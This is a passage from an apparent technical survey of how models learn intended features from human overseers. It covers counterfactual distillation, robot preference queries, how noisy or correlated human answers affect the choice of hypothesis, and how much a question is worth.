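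In another method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the person answers an easier question. An image generator alters a training picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and the person, acting as teacher, says which class the altered picture belongs to. Suppose the classifier relies on a watermark to detect smiles. The generator might make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged, so the classifier labels the picture "smiling". The teacher labels it "not smiling", and the program adds the picture to the training data with the teacher's label.

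The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature. RR-ClArC used either the true labels for the spurious feature or labels the researchers had obtained by inspecting groups of similar saliency maps.

| Intended feature / spurious feature | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, labels from inspection | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square / of the background (both classes biased) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
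| The same (one class biased) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smile / watermark (both classes biased) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tumour / colour cast of the hospital's slides (one class biased) | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle / its size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the best average on six of the nine dataset versions that Delzer and Bender tested, and RR-ClArC came second overall. Corrections can evidently repair a biased model, sometimes almost completely, but the results vary widely. Neither method improved the tumour classifier in the table, though both improved a tumour classifier trained on slides in which both classes were biased.

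Inspection was the weak point for RR-ClArC. On four of the nine versions, the researchers could not get usable labels from the saliency maps, even though they knew which spurious feature to look for. In one of these, the maps separated slides with a black bar across them from the rest, and the colour cast went unnoticed. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the images that inspection had put in one of the rare groups belonged there.

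Choosing among the repaired models was just as hard. Delzer and Bender trained many versions with different settings and kept the one that did best on the validation images. These included only two images from each rare group, so a bad model could get both right by luck. On the smiling faces, a version trained with the labels from inspection did about as well in the test as the best one trained with true labels. But choosing by validation results did not identify it, so the researchers could not have known without test labels that the correction had worked. After correcting a model, an overseer still needs some disagreement examples to check the result.

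CFKD comes close to supplying disagreement examples, since an altered picture that the classifier and the teacher label differently is an artificial one. The teacher only gives a label, so the most successful repair in the study did not ask anyone to correct a reason. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier work in which CFKD reduced a model's bias under a complete correlation. The other methods they tested can't be used in that case, because each needs at least some images that break the correlation.

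However, the teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on unbiased data, so the results apply to human teachers only if they label the altered pictures as well as that network did. People may not be able to do this for specialized images. When CFKD failed on the tumour slides, the researchers looked at the altered pictures and could not tell what was wrong with them.

### Comparing two movements

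The feature an overseer wants a robot to follow is often a matter of degree, such as how far to stay from a person while carrying coffee. In a *preference query*, the robot shows two movements and the overseer picks the better one. A useful pair is one that rival reward functions would rank differently, so it is the equivalent of a disagreement example for reward functions.

Before the robot can choose a pair, it has to work out what its earlier lessons left unclear. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues described a way to do this by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes 39, 40 and 41 centimetres from the laptop in three demonstrations, but 10, 35 and 60 centimetres from a person. The teacher was apparently controlling the first distance but not the second. What counts as a large variation differs between features, so the program compares each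 feature's variation with its variation in simulated demonstrations where the teacher did or did not attend to it.

Large variation can also mean that the feature doesn't matter, so a language model reads the task description and removes features that a typical person would not care about, such as the distance to an apple. The method thus sorts features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones.

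In a later paper, Merker and colleagues use these groups to correct the robot's starting beliefs, which they call an *informed prior*. For each feature, they first use a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, to summarize what the demonstrations suggest about θ, the weight the person gives that feature. They then edit the curves group by group. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this.

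| Feature | Belief from the demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop (well-taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to the person (underspecified) | 0.1 ± 0.1 | All values equally likely |
| Distance to the apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The edit matters most in the middle row, where the demonstrations have left the robot fairly sure that people hardly mind how close it comes, but the teacher was not paying attention. A robot that started from that belief would spend its first questions correcting it. With the informed prior, the robot is most uncertain about how much people mind its closeness, so a program that picks the pair of movements with the highest information gain will choose two that differ in how close the robot comes to the person.

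The robot also introduces its questions with a sentence such as "I'm uncertain about how to handle distance to the human", and asks the overseer to focus on that feature. This changes how the robot interprets the reply. The probability that the overseer prefers movement A to movement B is

exp(Σ βθφ(A)) / [ exp(Σ βθφ(A)) + exp(Σ βθφ(B)) ]

where φ again measures a feature of the movement, β is the attention that the overseer gives it, and each sum runs over all features. Without the sentence, the robot assumes equal attention to everything. With it, the robot sets β to zero for every feature it didn't name, and attributes the whole choice to the named one.

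In simulations, the informed prior brought the robot's behaviour closer to the true goal than standard preference learning did, by 13.0% after five answers and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four answers. But if the program wrongly grouped a well-taught feature with the underspecified ones, the robot discarded what it had correctly learned and had to relearn it from new answers.

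### Too many answers about one feature

The sentence had a less obvious drawback. When simulated people answered only about the named feature, the robot learned quickly at first. But if just one feature was underspecified, its performance peaked after a few answers and then declined. With the standard prior and answers about the named feature alone, performance levelled off below what it reached with ordinary answers.

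This happens because the answers contain no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. Merker and colleagues require the squares of all the weights to add up to at most 1, since only their relative size matters for choosing a movement. Suppose the laptop has a weight of 0.6. If people keep answering that the robot should stay farther from the person, the weight for that distance might rise to 0.9. But 0.6² + 0.9² is 1.17, which is over the limit, so the weight for the laptop has to fall to 0.44 or less. The robot then gives the laptop less room, even though nobody said that the laptop matters less.

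Merker and colleagues suggest widening the overseer's attention again as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested this. For example, a robot could name the feature in its first few questions, then stop naming it and show pairs in which staying farther from the person means going closer to the laptop.

### What 12 people taught the robot

Merker and colleagues also tested the informed prior and the sentence on the 12 people who compared simulated movements. Each participant worked under four conditions: neither aid, the informed prior alone, the sentence alone, and both. In each condition they did two tasks, one in which the laptop was underspecified and one in which the person was, and made ten comparisons per task, for a total of 80 answers each. The robot's movements were computer animations because many would have been unsafe to perform.

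After ten answers, both aids had significantly improved the robot's learned reward. Either one alone was better than neither, with no detectable difference between the two. Using both brought a significantly larger gain than expected from their separate effects. This makes sense because the prior leads the robot to ask about the right feature and the sentence leads the person to judge that feature.

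The sentence also made the task easier. Participants rated their workload at about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100 when they had the sentence and about 25 when they didn't. The prior made no difference to workload. Participants also understood the purpose of the questions better with the sentence, but they did not clearly prefer the conditions that included it. One participant was unsure how much priority the named feature should have over the rest, and another liked being the one to balance the features. The simulated robot lacked information about how to balance them.

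These results cover cases where every step before the participant's answer has gone right. Participants knew the four goals and had watched three good movements. The robot had the true grouping of the features, and the imperfect demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. Participants applied goals they had been given, as did the people who moved boxes onto faces.

The study also doesn't show why the sentence helped. It may have led people to give better answers, but in this method it also changes how the robot interprets those answers. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the change in interpretation can have the larger effect.

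### Asking for another demonstration

In that experiment, from the May paper, a different group of 12 people physically guided a real robot arm through the task. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for them, first performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen movements, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst and best available movements.

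| Request | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot performed its current best movement | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was the only request that helped, and the gain was small (0.021). But it was also the only condition in which the robot treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about one feature. When the researchers removed this treatment, the gain became a loss of 0.017. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

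A plausible explanation for the loss is that people who had heard the name of one feature paid less attention to the others. In the task about the person, the distance to the laptop varied about three times as much between participants as under the other two requests. A robot that treated this variation as intentional would infer that the laptop mattered less. So naming a feature can do harm unless the robot also disregards the rest of the demonstration.

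Naming the feature did change what people tried to teach, and most said afterwards that they had emphasized that feature. When they had only watched the robot's own attempt, they often misjudged what it had failed to learn. This is good evidence for naming the feature, because people who have to guess what the robot hasn't learned may correct something it already has.

### When a name leads the answer

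People who knew which feature the robot meant still differed in what they showed it. Some thought "distance to the laptop" meant they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and came closer than they had without the sentence. Others moved as far away as they could. In the task about the person, distance to the person varied between participants more than three times as much as under either of the other requests, though the average hardly changed. The researchers had told everyone to stay away from the laptop and the person, but the wording was still ambiguous. They suggest showing the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

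A comparison reduces this ambiguity, since the overseer sees both distances and only has to choose. But the comparison study also forced a choice, offering a button for each movement and none for "it makes no difference". An overseer might not care about the laptop because it is broken. If the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks them to focus on it, they may reasonably conclude that the distance should matter. They would then choose the movement that stays farther away every time, and the robot would learn a preference that its question had created.

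An overseer who ignores the sentence causes a different error. Suppose movement A stays further from the person but tilts the cup, and the overseer picks movement B to avoid spilling the coffee. The robot has set its attention weight for the cup to zero, so it interprets the choice as a preference for passing closer to the person.

Neither study could detect a preference that the question itself had created. The method is meant to distinguish inattention from indifference, but the researchers had told every participant that all four features mattered, so nobody had reason to be indifferent. Merker and colleagues propose asking whether the feature matters at all before asking for demonstrations, and the same question would make sense before a comparison. To test this remedy, researchers would have to let people set their own goals, include some features they don't care about, and sometimes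 have the robot name the wrong feature.

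## What wrong answers do to the choice

An overseer who misses the tank in a dark photograph, misreads a saliency map or follows a leading question gives the model a wrong answer. How much this harms the model's choice of feature depends most on whether the wrong answers share a cause, but also on how many answers the model collects and how it combines them.

### How many answers outweigh random mistakes

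Suppose one of two hypotheses is the intended rule. The overseer answers m of the model's questions about disagreement examples, so each correct answer supports the intended rule and each wrong answer supports its rival. Each answer is wrong with probability e, which is below one half, independently of the others. The model keeps the hypothesis that more answers support.

It can choose wrongly only if at least half of the answers are wrong. Let X be the number of wrong answers, and let t = 1/2 − e be the distance between the expected share of wrong answers and one half. For any positive number s,

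P(X ≥ m/2) ≤ E[ exp(s(X − m/2)) ]

because the exponential is never negative and is at least 1 whenever X ≥ m/2. Since the answers are independent, the right-hand side is a product of m equal factors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about quantities that lie between 0 and 1, shows that each factor is at most exp(s²/8 − st). The product is smallest when s = 4t, which gives

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−2m(1/2 − e)²)

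The exact probability is the sum of the binomial terms C(m, j) eʲ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ʲ for every j above m/2. The table uses odd numbers of answers to avoid ties.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Wrong choice after 5 answers | Wrong choice after 17 answers | Answers needed for a 5% failure rate | Answers needed according to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 4.0% | 17 | 38 |
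| 0.45 | 40.7% | 33.7% | 269 | 600 |

The bound is safe, but it overestimates the number of answers needed by at least a factor of two. It is right that this number grows with 1/(1/2 − e)², so halving the gap between e and 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

People's error rates in the experiments described earlier cover this whole range, from about 12% on Socrates's multiple-choice questions to 46% on curves with highlighting that was only 70% correct. A few answers are plenty at a 12% error rate, but hundreds might not be enough at 46%.

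Lee and colleagues use the same inequality to prove their bound for choosing among N heads, where Δ is the difference between the two lowest error rates. The program can pick the wrong head only if it mismeasures at least one head's error rate by more than Δ/2. The probability of such an error is at most 2exp(−mΔ²/2) for any one head, so the probability of at least one among the N heads is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to the acceptable failure rate δ gives m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ².

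That proof assumes randomly chosen target examples, so it doesn't cover the high-disagreement examples that DivDis normally selects. It also takes the labels as correct, but random errors are easy to add. If the overseer gives the wrong label with probability e, a head whose true error rate is l will appear to have an error rate of e + (1 − 2e)l. All differences between heads therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the formula becomes

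m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / ((1 − 2e)²Δ²)

Choosing between two heads whose error rates differ by 50 points, with 95% confidence, took about 35 labels when all of them were correct. It takes about 55 if 10% are wrong, 220 if 30% are wrong, and 3,500 if 45% are wrong.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, points out that a program needs far fewer labels if it draws its random examples only from those on which the two hypotheses disagree. If they disagree about a tenth of the photographs and one of them is always right, their error rates differ by 10 points overall but by 100 points on those examples. With correct labels, the formula then gives 9 labels instead of nearly 900.

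### When one mistake removes the right rule

With many hypotheses, the quickest strategy is to ask the question that splits them most evenly and discard every hypothesis that contradicts the answer. Nowak calls this generalized binary search. The search never restores a discarded hypothesis, so one wrong answer eliminates the right one for good. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the ten answers needed for about a thousand hypotheses are all correct only 35% of the time.

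The obvious repair is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Nowak proves that if the noise-free search needs n₀ questions and answers are wrong with probability at most α, then

R = ln(n₀/δ) / (1/2 − α)²

repetitions of each question are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 34 repetitions. The exact binomial calculation is kinder. Seven repetitions, or 70 answers in all, already succeed 97% of the time.

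A better fix is to lower the probability of a hypothesis that contradicts an answer without discarding it. After each answer, the program multiplies each hypothesis's probability by 1 − β if it agrees with the answer and by β if it disagrees, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β is a cautious guess at the error rate, between the true rate and one half.

Four rules fitted the cow and camel photographs, and the overseer means the animal rule. They label photograph A correctly, and that label favours the animal and background rules. They then mislabel photograph C, where the correct label would have favoured the animal and lighting rules. Generalized binary search would keep only the background rule and stop. With β = 0.2, the probabilities change as follows.

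| After | Animal | Background | Lighting | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A, correct label | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| C, wrong label | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% |
| A photograph like C, correct label | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Another like C, correct label | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

Because of the mistake, the method needed two extra answers. Nowak proves that a version of this method that occasionally chooses between two questions at random needs a number of answers proportional to log(N/δ) for N hypotheses. That is within a constant factor of the best possible, while the bound for repeating questions is worse by a logarithmic factor. The proof requires β to exceed the true error rate, so it does not cover an overseer who errs more often than the developer assumed. It also requires a set of questions in which a program can get from any question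 to any other in steps that each change only one hypothesis's answer.

Errors also make it harder to choose which questions to ask. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives an example with three possible causes, two of which call for the same action. A natural extension of a proven noise-free method scores each test by how much it should reduce the total weight of the pairs of causes that still need telling apart. A pure coin toss scores 0.18, higher than the 0.112 for an error-free test that would identify one of the causes, because random answers reduce the weight of every pair without favouring any cause. The paper's own method subtracts that effect, so a coin toss scores zero.

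### When most people make the same mistake

Nowak's analysis treats each answer to a repeated question as independent. But a person asked the same question a minute later may remember what they said. Asking other people may not help either, because they could misread the question for the same reason.

If 70% of people misread a question, collecting more votes makes the wrong choice more likely, the reverse of the pattern in the table of wrong choices. A single answer is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote among 5 people is wrong 84% of the time, and a majority vote among 17 is wrong 96% of the time.

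The railway study by Müller and Klausing suggests how this could happen. In it, 14 people preferred the irrelevant background to be kept and 5 preferred it to be varied. The study is only an analogy, because the participants rated a simulated AI and did not vote on which hypothesis a model should keep. If they had voted, and voters in general split in the same proportion, a single voter would have chosen wrongly 74% of the time, a majority vote among 5 people 88% of the time, and one among 11 people about 96%. The split is also weak evidence of a shared preference, since chance alone would produce one at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

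An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in particular questions. Suppose everyone misreads the same 30% of questions and no one misreads the rest. Asking a hundred people one question and taking the majority answer then fails 30% of the time, as often as asking one person. Asking one person 17 different questions and taking the majority answer fails only 4% of the time, if the misread questions are scattered at random. It is therefore usually better to ask about new disagreement examples than to collect more votes on the same one. New examples don't help, however, if people misread all of them for the same reason, for instance because every tank is hidden in shadow.

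Partial correlation also limits what votes can achieve. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where each of N voters is right with probability p and ρ is the average correlation between any two. With independent voters, the variance falls towards zero as N grows, but with correlated voters it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred votes are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than ten.

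*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. People may share errors less than models do, but nothing ensures that their errors are independent.

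More elaborate ways of combining votes help with some of this. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on the true category, as when people miss a tank more often than they report one that isn't there. With three votes per item, the majority was right 79.4% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each category, was right 88.1% of the time. But it still assumes that annotators err independently once the true category is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three judges, two of which have similar training and tend to fail together. In that case, even a program that knows each judge's exact accuracy reaches the wrong verdict if it assumes the judges err independently.

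Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study the problem when reviewers check an existing label, such as a verdict that one chatbot answer is better than another. If the reviewers all favour the longer answer, a program that counts their reviews as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the label is right, a 20% chance that it is wrong and reviewers judge it fairly, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and a shared bias makes them like it. Reviewers approve a right label 90% of the time. They approve a wrong one 20% of the time if they are fair and 90% of the time if they are biased. After five approvals, a program that ignores bias will calculate a 99.96% chance that the label is right. A program that considers all three possibilities will reach 75% and stay there, because biased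 reviewers approve a wrong label as often as they would a right one.

More reviews of this kind don't help, so the program needs different evidence. JABER can request a new label, pass the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. In simulations where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by 4.65% on average. The gain is small, but the method it beat also accounted for bias and differed only in tracking the bias and the label's correctness as separate probabilities.

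### What repeated and reversed questions reveal

Asking the same question twice is an easy way to measure random error. If each answer is independently wrong with probability e, two answers to a yes-or-no question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% for e = 0.1 and 42% for e = 0.3. But a person who misreads the question the same way both times will give the same answer twice, so repeating the question won't reveal the error.

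*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows that people can be fairly consistent in their own ratings but agree much less with one another. People rated how similar pairs of texts were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. They may have had different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant.

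People also choose less consistently when they care less about the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They were so inconsistent about responses they had first called "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements. An overseer who can only press one of two buttons can't show the model whether a preference is slight or strong.

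*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to people who answer the repeats consistently. This reduces the influence of careless answers, but someone who consistently mistakes "distance to the laptop" for a safe working distance would still receive full weight.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating the question and also changing its wording and the order of the options. Swapping the positions of two saliency maps, for example, would expose an overseer who always picks the one on the left. They warn that these checks miss a consistent misreading. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass them all and still be answering a different question. To find such misreadings, they suggest comparing responses from different groups or asking people how they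 understand the terms.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how removing the least consistent annotators changes two existing collections of human judgements. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the inconsistent answers had leaned in one direction instead of cancelling out, and collecting more answers would not have corrected this.

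A developer who suspects that overseers share a misreading could present the same choice to them in another form. If they prefer the tank classifier's saliency map but label dark tanks the way the brightness classifier does, at least one kind of question is misleading them. If their answers to both kinds favour the same rule, that is better evidence than twice as many answers to one kind.

### Answers that name a feature

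An overseer can also give a reason with each correction. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) analyses a learner that receives both.

1. The learner predicts a label for a new example and points to an earlier example with that label as its precedent.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that the new example has and the precedent lacks.
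3. The learner narrows the rule it built on the precedent so that it no longer covers examples with that feature.

Suppose the learner labels a photograph of a dark tank "forest" and points to a photograph of a dark forest. The overseer replies that the first photograph shows a tank, which has a gun turret. If the overseer had instead mentioned the road in that photograph, the answer would have been true of these two photographs but would have taught the learner a bad rule.

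The theory assumes that the teacher's concept consists of m groups of examples, each with a single label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. With a perfect teacher, the learner makes at most about m² mistakes, however many features exist. To allow for errors, Dasgupta and Sabato introduce two more numbers. There are at most k exceptions, on which the teacher may answer wrongly, and at most s of them lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same precedent. The learner waits until s + 1 answers have named a feature before it changes a rule, so at least one of those answers must be sound. It then makes at most

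(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. For five groups and no exceptions, that is 30. With ten exceptions that nearly all point to different features (s = 1), it is 300, and with ten that may all point to the same one (s = 10), it is 840. Shared errors are again more expensive than scattered ones.

Treating the wrong answers as correct and building a more complicated rule around them can be far worse. Dasgupta and Sabato describe a case in which one exception forces a learner with 1,000 features to replace a single group with at least 1,001 groups. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) later presented methods whose mistakes grow in proportion to the number of exceptions instead of its square. All of these are worst-case guarantees. They show that a program can tolerate some bad reasons from an overseer, but they don't measure how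 often people give bad reasons.

### When no hypothesis is right

Most of these guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is the intended rule, but the methods for building hypotheses cannot ensure this. *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) showed that random errors at a bounded rate add little to the number of labels a learner needs if one hypothesis is perfectly right, but that most of the advantage of choosing questions carefully can disappear if none is.

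*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) states that if the best available hypothesis has an error rate of η, there are data on which any learner needs about η²/ε² labels to find one whose error rate is within ε of η. For η = 10%, getting within one percentage point takes about 100 labels, and within a tenth of a point about 10,000. In an error-free binary search, ten times the precision takes only three or four more labels.

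*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) notes that two wrong hypotheses are enough to cause the trouble, even when the overseer labels everything correctly. Suppose the model has learned one rule based on brightness and another based on the colour of the sky. On photographs where they disagree, the brightness rule correctly identifies tanks 51% of the time and the sky rule 49% of the time. Finding the better rule is as hard as telling a right rule from a wrong one when 49% of the overseer's answers are wrong, and it takes almost 7,000 labels to be 95% sure. The effort is also pointless, since neither rule detects tanks. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that the savings in labels return if the classifier may decline to answer, even when declining is penalised only slightly less than guessing. It can then pass the doubtful photographs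 to a person and need not settle which of two poor rules is better.

A related difficulty is that some errors persist when the question is repeated. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) assumes that each example has one fixed label, so the learner has to average out mistakes by asking about other examples. Their method estimates how noisy the labels are in different regions of the data and avoids wasting questions where they are nearly random. Under a common assumption that limits how many examples have nearly random labels, they prove that choosing which examples to ask about eventually always needs fewer labels than random sampling. But Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy point out that assumptions of this kind also require the best possible rule to be among the hypotheses the learner considers.

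Nowak offers a safeguard against a search that has gone wrong. A third of the answers go to the search, a third to random examples, and the last third to random examples where the winners of the first two rounds disagree. With n answers in total, the expected error of the final choice is at most √(3/n) above that of the better winner, or 10 percentage points for 300 answers. The procedure still returns a winner when every candidate is bad.

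Adding "none of these" to the list of hypotheses solves part of the problem. For example, suppose two classifiers disagree about 16 photographs, the developer expects 10% of answers to be wrong, and 9 answers favour the first classifier while 7 favour the second. If the two classifiers are the only hypotheses, the odds are 9² to 1 in favour of the first, which gives it a probability of 98.8%. If "none of these" is included with a starting probability of 10%, and under it each answer is equally likely to favour either classifier, the nearly even split raises its probability to 98.9%.

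When the question shows two maps or two concepts, the overseer can choose "none of these" directly. Some people will choose it when they are only unsure, so the wording needs care. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the pattern of answers. Separate buttons for "both are wrong" and "I can't tell" would distinguish a missing hypothesis from an unclear question.

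The winning head also needs a test on fresh examples, because its score on the examples used to select it overstates its accuracy. If 64 heads all guess at random on 16 examples, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them gets 12 or more right. The fresh examples should be a random sample of the target data, including examples on which all the heads agree, since they may all be wrong there.

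If the labels are perfect and a classifier gets 29 random examples right, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. But if the overseer mislabels one example in ten, even a perfect classifier will match all 29 labels only 5% of the time. The developer therefore has to allow for the overseer's error rate, which the repeated questions revealed, and have someone recheck each mismatch.

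## When a question is worth its cost

Asking more questions can make up for many wrong answers, but each question takes the overseer's time, and collecting the target data may take even more work. Before a model can ask about a dark tank, someone has to find a photograph of one, and examples of a rare disease or a dangerous robot movement are much harder to get. Some questions also need an expert to answer them.

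An overseer can spend longer waiting for a model to retrain than answering questions. In *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009), people labeled data in two-minute rounds, and the program took three to six minutes on average to retrain between rounds. DivDis avoids this delay because it finishes training its classifiers before the overseer labels anything.

Questions also interrupt people. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* describes a 2010 experiment in which a robot's constant questions made the interaction undesirable. The experimenters suggested letting the teacher decide when the robot may ask. But Cakmak et al. (2010) found in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that only received lessons, and thought it easier to teach. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012)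 report in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they think are bad. A bad question may therefore not only take up a few seconds but also make people less willing to answer the next one.

### Labels, features and demonstrations

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed people answering two kinds of question about texts. People took 14.3 seconds on average to read a document and choose its category, such as baseball or hockey, and 2.8 seconds to say whether a single word or short phrase would help tell the categories apart.

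People were fairly good at judging words. Of the words they picked, 58% were among the 20 that best predicted the category in the full data, and they found 65% of those 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 35% and 38%. But these scores measure whether people know which words predict the category, so anyone who rejected a highly predictive word as spurious would have scored lower, even though an overseer may want to exclude such a word.

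Raghavan and colleagues then simulated a program that asked about one document and up to ten words in each round, using the judgements people had already given. The program multiplied the counts of approved words by ten so that the classifier would rely on them more. With the same number of documents, this was a large improvement. But judging ten words takes 28 seconds, so a round with words can take three times as long as a document alone. Seven such rounds take up to five minutes, enough time to label about 21 documents without words. The last two columns of the table therefore give the fairer comparison. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

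| Categories | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Spending the time on documents worked slightly better for four of the five topics. For the hurricane, spending it on words worked far better, probably because few news stories were about the hurricane and its name identifies them. Most of the benefit came in the first ten rounds, by which time the program had usually asked about the important words.

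Some quick questions are hard to answer. On a scale where 5 means very easy, people rated questions about words 3.8 and questions about documents 4.2, and those who knew little about a topic found the word questions very hard. One person did not recognise "ct" as an abbreviation for cents until she read the documents. But another, who had no background in finance and often confused reports of earnings with reports of acquisitions, found 14 of the 20 most useful words.

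Feature questions save more time when an example is slow to label. Druck and colleagues had people divide apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and contact details, which meant labelling every word. At 0.7 seconds per word, an average advertisement took about 80 seconds. Saying that "call" usually indicates contact details took 4 seconds, and skipping an unclear word took 2. In a simulation of ten minutes' work, feature questions produced 74.6% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the best method that asked for labelled advertisements. Three people who tried both also got better results with feature questions.

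Asking about features would save little time with the tank classifier, because labelling a photograph as "tank" takes about as long as answering a question about a feature. It could still help if no photograph of a dark tank was available.

Cakmak and Thomaz compared three kinds of question a robot can ask a person. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the way it grips an object matters.

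Researchers at Georgia Tech had 12 people learn four simple tasks from videos and ask whatever questions they liked. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Most questions needed only a yes or no. When the researchers then had people teach a robot, 72% of the participants called feature queries the smartest, according to the university, but participants found label queries the easiest to answer. That is a good reason to expect people to accept feature queries, but it doesn't show that they answer them correctly.

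A few feature questions can reduce the number of labels a robot needs. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot learned nine spatial concepts, such as "near" and "upright". It first asked whether the concept involved only one object, whether absolute or relative position mattered, and whether size mattered. The answers let the program drop irrelevant measurements, and all nine concepts then took fewer examples to learn.

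Bobu and colleagues also report that an expert needed 2 minutes to label 100 situations and 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations. For most concepts, a demonstration taught the robot more than a label for a random situation, mainly because random situations rarely contain, say, one object above another. But when the program chose which situations to label, accuracy could reach 80% after 500 labels, which take as long as 100 demonstrations.

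In these experiments, a program that always had the right concept supplied the answers. The researchers also flipped some of the labels, and the method still worked with error rates of up to about 10%. They did not test wrong answers to the three feature questions. Those could do more damage, because a person who wrongly says that size doesn't matter removes it from everything the robot learns afterwards.

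### The value of an answer

A model should ask when

expected loss without the answer − expected loss with the answer > cost of the question

Suppose a model gives the tank rule a probability of 80% and the brightness rule 20%, and using the wrong rule would waste 100 minutes of someone's work. Without an answer from the overseer, the model should use the tank rule, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 minutes. An overseer who is always right would reduce that loss to zero, so the answer is worth 20 minutes.

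If the overseer is wrong 10% of the time, an answer of "brightness" raises the probability of the brightness rule to 69%, so the model should switch. It follows the answer either way and is wrong 10% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 10. The answer is therefore worth 10.

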